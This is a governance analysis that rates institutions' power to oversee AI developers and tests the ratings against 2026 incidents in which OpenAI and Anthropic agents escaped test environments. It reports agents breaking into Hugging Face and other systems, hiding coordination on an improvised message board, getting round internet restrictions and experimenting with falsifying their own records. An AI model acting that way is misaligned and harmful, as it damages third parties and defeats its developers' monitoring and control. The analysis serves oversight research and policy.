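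An average also lets a high rating make up for a low one. In another of the handbook's examples, a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators has the same average as one that scores 6 on all four. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives 2.14 and 6. A geometric mean would also give body A zero, which seems right for a task that needs both evaluation and enforcement. But the levels on the 0–3 scale show only the order of the ratings. The step from 1 to 2 may be much bigger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3, so neither adding nor multiplying the ratings has a clear meaning.

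According to the OECD handbook, a weighted average is valid only if the trade-off between any two indicators doesn't depend on the other indicators. Governance tasks usually don't meet this condition. For example, better testers help a regulator a lot if it can access models, but very little if it can't.

Giving points for rank avoids the problem of unequal steps, but the order can then change with which candidates are included. In an example with four countries and seven indicators, the handbook gives three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. Removing the last-placed country and scoring the rest again reverses the order of the other three. A ranking of AI institutions made this way could have a different winner if a weak body such as the US–China channel were left out.

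Averaging ratings is defensible when their units are comparable and a high rating on one measure can make up for a low rating on another. For example, a funder who wants more public information about models could count how many of ten useful documents each developer publishes. Each document is worth having without the others, so a developer that publishes eight is doing better than one that publishes four, unless some documents matter far more than others.

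### Writing the task as a chain

When a task takes several steps, it is better to list them and ask who can perform each. Bodies that can perform the same step are substitutes, so the step gets the rating of the best one. The steps can't replace each other, so the task gets the rating of its weakest step. This method needs only the order of the ratings. A *pivotal body* is the only one that can perform a particular step.

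For example, the task might be to keep an unsafe model off the EU market when an American developer that already sells other models in Europe is about to launch a new closed one.

1. *Someone obtains information about the danger.* The AI Office can ask for it, and AISI, CAISI or METR may find it in tests.
2. *Someone tests the model.* AISI, CAISI and METR can do this if the developer agrees. The AI Office can demand access, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes this power as covering models before release, which some lawyers dispute.
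3. *Someone orders the developer to hold the model back.* The Commission can do this, and in urgent cases can act before it opens proceedings.
4. *The developer complies.*

Testing is the weak step in the chain and lowers its rating from 2 to 1–2. The AI Office rates 2 for formal power at each of the first three steps, but only 1–2 for its capacity to test. AISI has the capacity to test but rates 1 for formal power.

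Removing AISI, CAISI or METR alone leaves other testers, so none of them is pivotal. But all three need the developer's consent, and a single refusal would remove them all, leaving only the AI Office's small staff and any experts it could appoint in time. The removal test should therefore also cover groups of bodies that depend on the same decision.

For a European legislator, the Commission is pivotal because nobody else in Europe could give the order on safety grounds. The DPC could object to a launch over personal data, but not because the model is good at hacking. The US Commerce Department could cut off European users, as it did in June 2026, but the EU can't instruct it to.

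The developer is pivotal too, because it controls the servers. If it ignored an order, the Commission could fine it and perhaps put pressure on the companies that distribute its products. The Commission already questions distributors about other AI products, and on 2 December it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about apps that create fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Removing an app would inconvenience ordinary users but have little effect on businesses that connect to the model directly.

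### Stopping the same model inside the company

Now suppose the task is to stop the developer's own staff from using the model. Outsiders depend on the company for most of their information, and testers still need its consent. The biggest change is in who can order the staff to stop.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a French news report, points out that despite the AI Act's research exemption, Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. The Commission has sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each about last summer's escapes from test environments, and it received their replies on 24 November. It asked, among other things, how they have changed their risk assessments since. Even if a court agrees that Article 55 covers internal research, a duty to assess risks is a weak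 basis for ordering an American company to switch off a model in its own offices.

The US Commerce Department could do only part of the job, because its June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees but not its American ones. That leaves the developer, and the comparison needs to treat a company as separate offices, just as it does a government. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. It also urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. In both companies, the executives appear to be pivotal.

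| Body removed | Keep the model off the EU market | Stop its use inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, CAISI or METR | Other testers remain | Other testers remain, if the developer agrees |
| The Commission, with its AI Office | Nobody in Europe can give the order | Little changes, unless the Commission's legal argument succeeds |
| US Commerce Department | The chain still works | Nobody outside can bar foreign employees |
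| The developer's executives | Nobody can carry out the order | Nobody can give the order or carry it out |

The matrix ratings are the same for both tasks, so averaging them would have ranked the bodies in the same order each time. But the chains show that a campaigner worried about products should watch Brussels, while one worried about internal use should look first at how the companies make decisions.

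### What a published index can measure

The AI Safety Index is a careful example of the kind of score the chain method avoids. Seven outside experts graded companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and existential safety. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators within each domain. The Future of Life Institute then averaged their grades for each domain and gave the six domains equal weight in the overall grade. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each one on existential safety would make up 1/24 of the overall grade and each one on information sharing 1/60. That balance may be sensible, but it results partly from how many indicators each domain contains.

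The evidence also varies between companies. The four lowest-scoring companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Their practices may be worse, or the reviewers may have had less evidence. The institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't independently verify what companies say.

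The index grades how companies behave and doesn't measure who could make them change. Mistral's last place, for example, is not evidence that the AI Office is weak. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the office could enforce the rules on models. The Commerce Department's suspension of Anthropic's models also came too late to affect the grades. The Foundation Model Transparency Index can similarly show that a company discloses little, but not who could force it to disclose more.

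An index can still be a source of leverage. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies, and a single grade helps because journalists can report it in one line. It is harder to show that the pressure works. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest edition after publishing a fuller safety framework, but it also faced approaching legal deadlines in the EU and the US.

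### Two checks on the result

A second rater should score the matrix from the same scale and evidence, without seeing the first rater's scores. The share of identical ratings overstates how well the two raters agree, because some matches happen by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, and it equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Suppose two raters agree on 75% of ratings, and each gives 10% zeros, 30% ones, 50% twos and 10% threes. Chance alone would produce 36% agreement (0.1² + 0.3² + 0.5² + 0.1²), so kappa is 0.39 / 0.64, or about 0.61.

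The reasons for disagreement are more useful than the number. If the raters used different documents, they should exchange them and rate again. If they understood a level differently, its definition needs rewriting. If they still disagree after that, the table should show their ratings as a range. Nobody has yet rated the matrix above a second time, so it reflects one reading of the evidence. The AI Safety Index had several reviewers, but their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see where they disagreed.

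The other check is to change each uncertain rating by one point and see whether the conclusion changes. In the example, B scores higher than A under equal weights, but the two tie if B's enforcement rating is lowered from 3 to 2. The table shows the same check for the two chains.

| Rating changed | Keep the model off the EU market | Stop its use inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation capacity, from 3 to 2 | No change | No change |
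| AI Office's evaluation capacity, from 2 to 1 | The Commission relies on outside testers | No change |
| AI Office's enforcement power, from 2 to 1 | Nobody in Europe can give a binding order | No change |
| AI Office's enforcement power, from 2 to 3 | No change | The Commission can give the order too |
| US Commerce Department's enforcement power, from 2 to 1 | No change | Foreign employees can keep using the model |

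The developer remains pivotal to both tasks no matter which rating changes. The finding that no outside body can fully stop internal use is less certain, because it depends on how far the Commission's powers extend into research. The proceedings that Bloomberg expects against OpenAI and Anthropic could help settle the extent of those powers.

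## Checking the comparison against the agent incidents of 2026

The proceedings that Bloomberg expects would concern the most serious AI incidents of 2026. Many of the bodies in the matrix responded to those incidents, so the incidents are a useful test of the ratings. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment where they were being tested for hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

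### Who knew what, and when

The count of 700 comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR and Redwood Research, both independent groups. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team at OpenAI | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
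| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had caused an outage; the responders didn't grasp what the other team had seen |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken in; Hugging Face contained it and told the public |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Something unusual was happening inside OpenAI's own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI's security staff | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |
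| 21 July | The public | The agents belonged to OpenAI |

OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and the break-in began four days later. One team had seen a warning about eight weeks before the company understood what its agents were doing. That team knew in May, but the people handling the July outage did not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs.

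OpenAI also needed its victim's help to work out what had happened. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some login credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. There is no public sign that a regulator or safety institute helped to identify the attacker. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in.

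The matrix lacks a row for victims and should have one, because Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion five days before OpenAI did. Outsiders found other cases too. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a software distribution service.

The Australian government was a victim in a separate case, in which an OpenAI model in training breached a Medicare portal for health statistics. To judge whether OpenAI was slow to notify the government, a rater needs to know when OpenAI's staff identified the breach and when they reported it to the government. Australia had no AI regulator that could demand those dates, so a public hearing is the obvious place to ask for them.

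### The response

The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* describes the Commission's first reaction. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* gives the dates of the companies' replies to the Commission's later questions.

| Date | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | METR and Redwood agree terms with OpenAI for an outside investigation | METR |
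| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its own models | The Indian Express |
| 31 July | Commission officials say both companies briefed them before going public | The Indian Express |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training | Axios |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs | METR |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has reported an incident involving an Austrian website | Cornelißen |
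| By 11 September | US senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Axios |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman says it could recall models | Cornelißen |
| 9 October | The AI Office's scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control | European Commission |
| October | The Commission asks both companies about the break-ins | Bloomberg |
| 24 November | The Commission receives their replies | KultureGeek |

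The developers themselves decided to pause training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, two days after publishing its report. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported.

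These pauses fit the earlier finding that only a developer's executives can stop work inside the company. But the executives may have acted under outside pressure, since the FTC was already investigating the industry.

The comparison should also have included a row for Congress. A Senate committee can subpoena an American company's documents, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do. But an inquiry by one senator is only a request until a committee issues a subpoena.

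### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. Two METR employees and one from Redwood then worked at OpenAI for six days. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They started with about 285 records of what individual agents had done and thought, and ended with about 1,300.

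METR had recently described what a full investigation of such an incident would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The table compares those needs with what was provided.

| What a full investigation needs | What METR and Redwood got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
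| Complete records of the agents' actions | A little over 90% of the activity on the agents' message board, by METR's estimate |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |
| The causes in training, and whether the fixes would work | Both out of scope |

OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated the main model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and everything before 26 June, including the warnings in May. METR's report therefore can't settle whether OpenAI should have prevented the break-in, which is probably the first thing a regulator would want to know.

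OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had over 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it was aware while drafting that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

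A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get, by law if necessary. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. There is some evidence that METR could disagree with its host. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

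The material was too long for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. A capacity rating of 2 for METR still seems fair, but much of that capacity here came from the company under investigation.

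### The AI Office before and after 2 August

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers 12 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains that the AI Act's duties on model providers had already applied for a year, but the Commission couldn't yet investigate breaches, order changes or impose fines.

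| AI Office rating | 1 August | 2 August | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information: formal power | 1 | 2 | Providers had cooperated by choice and now had to answer |
| Evaluation: formal power | 0–1 | 2 | Access to models had depended on what companies offered |
| Enforcement: formal power | 0 | 2 | The Commission could now give orders and impose fines |
| Information: capacity | 2 | 2 | The EU was adding 38 people to the office, but the rating counts only existing staff |

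The higher ratings made little immediate difference to what the office learned. Both companies had briefed the Commission before its powers began. The Commission had sent its first formal requests by 26 August, when *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them. It asked about the break-ins in October and received the replies 18 weeks after OpenAI's admission, whereas METR had published its findings within five weeks of it.

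But the Commission could ask questions that METR's terms excluded. It asked about the number of incidents, European victims and changes to risk assessments. It also has the right to interview company staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). METR's work was better for understanding the agents quickly, while the Commission's questions were better for checking whether the companies had fixed the problem.

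The episode also helps to settle the AI Office's rating for its capacity to evaluate models, which was 1–2 because it was unclear who in the EU had tested Anthropic's Mythos. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. This points towards a 1, unless the AI Office was also running tests that it hasn't disclosed.

On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The office's score for demonstrated use of enforcement stays at 0 because Regnier only threatened a sanction.

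The office also depended on OpenAI to report incidents promptly. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen cites a report in The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Regnier wouldn't say when OpenAI's report had arrived.

### Does the AI Act cover a test before release?

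According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, legal experts doubt that the AI Act covers the summer's incidents, because it has a research exemption. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

The Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico gave the Hugging Face case as an example of a model escaping and affecting the EU market, which would bring it under the Act. The argument has some force, because breaking into another company's systems is hard to describe as research. But the Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the market, and when a model escapes from a laboratory, no one has placed it on the market.

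The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but this exception probably won't help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and OpenAI had planned an isolated test.

A better argument may be that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already a public product. If OpenAI was offering it in the EU by July, the Act's duties applied to OpenAI for that model. Cornelißen reports that the Commission has declined to say which versions were available in Europe. OpenAI could reply that the tested version lacked the public safeguards and that the research model caused most of the damage.

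The dates are also a problem, because the attack took place three weeks before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. OpenAI could argue that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case over later conduct, such as a late incident report or a failure to improve risk assessments after the attack. It could also point to a victim in the EU, the Graz wiki. OpenAI filed a report about the wiki, but that doesn't prove the Act applied, since a cautious company might report an incident anyway.

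This dispute justifies the ± on the AI Office's formal power over information and enforcement. If a court accepts the official's argument, developers will have to answer the office's questions about some unreleased models, but mainly after something has gone wrong.

### Anthropic's incidents and AISI's tests

Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins at outside organisations. Three in 140,000 is about 0.002%, but this isn't a reliable failure rate because the models could reach the internet only in runs with a configuration error. The rate should be based on the number of those runs, which could be far smaller.

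The error occurred at Irregular, a company Anthropic used for testing, according to KultureGeek. The capacity to evaluate dangerous models should therefore include the ability to contain them, which the earlier list of components left out.

AISI has also had trouble with containment, and published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own cyber testing. METR links to that report when it notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Publishing the report supports AISI's strong record on publication, but the incident is a reason to keep the ± on its capacity rating of 3.

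AISI also measured how often agents in a simulated test attacked targets they weren't authorized to attack. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, The Next Web reported in September. At a rate of 6.3%, an evaluator who ran the test ten times would have a 52% chance of seeing no violation (0.937¹⁰ ≈ 0.52), so a short evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before July could easily have missed this tendency.

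### Where the ratings worked and where they failed

| Body | What the ratings suggested | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's executives | Only they could stop internal use | They paused training and shut down the main model | Good |
| METR | Access by consent, on the developer's terms | Six days on site, with a restricted scope | Good |
| AI Office | Able to demand answers, but slow to enforce | Replies in November, no penalty by early December | Good |
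| AISI | The strongest tester | No public sign that it had tested the main model | Poor |
| US Commerce Department | Able to suspend a model | No public action over the attack | Poor |
| California | Entitled to incident reports | Unknown | Can't tell |

AISI's high capacity made little difference because it was rated for testing models before their public release, and the main model was never going to be released. A better matrix would rate access to research models separately. The Commerce Department's ratings showed that it could restrict a model, but not when it would want to. Its export controls would also have had little effect on a model that only OpenAI used.

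California's position is harder to judge because it is unclear whether the attack was a critical safety incident under SB 53, and the state keeps reports of such incidents confidential. If it was, OpenAI had until about 4 August to report it, counting 15 days from 20 July. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, but it also counts a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had experimented with falsifying their own records, so OpenAI may have had a duty to report.

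The good fits are weaker evidence than they seem, because the ratings date from December and draw on some of the same events. METR's score of 2 for demonstrated use, for example, rests partly on this investigation. A fairer test would give a new rater only the evidence available on 6 July and then compare those ratings with what followed. Even that test would cover only American companies that disclosed their incidents, so it couldn't show how the same institutions would deal with a Chinese developer or one that hid an attack.

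The December ratings imply that OpenAI and Anthropic will keep answering the Commission's questions, that the Commission is more likely to obtain commitments in 2027 than to impose a fine, and that it won't order either company to withdraw a model over the summer's incidents. If it does order a withdrawal and the company complies, the AI Office's enforcement ratings were too low.
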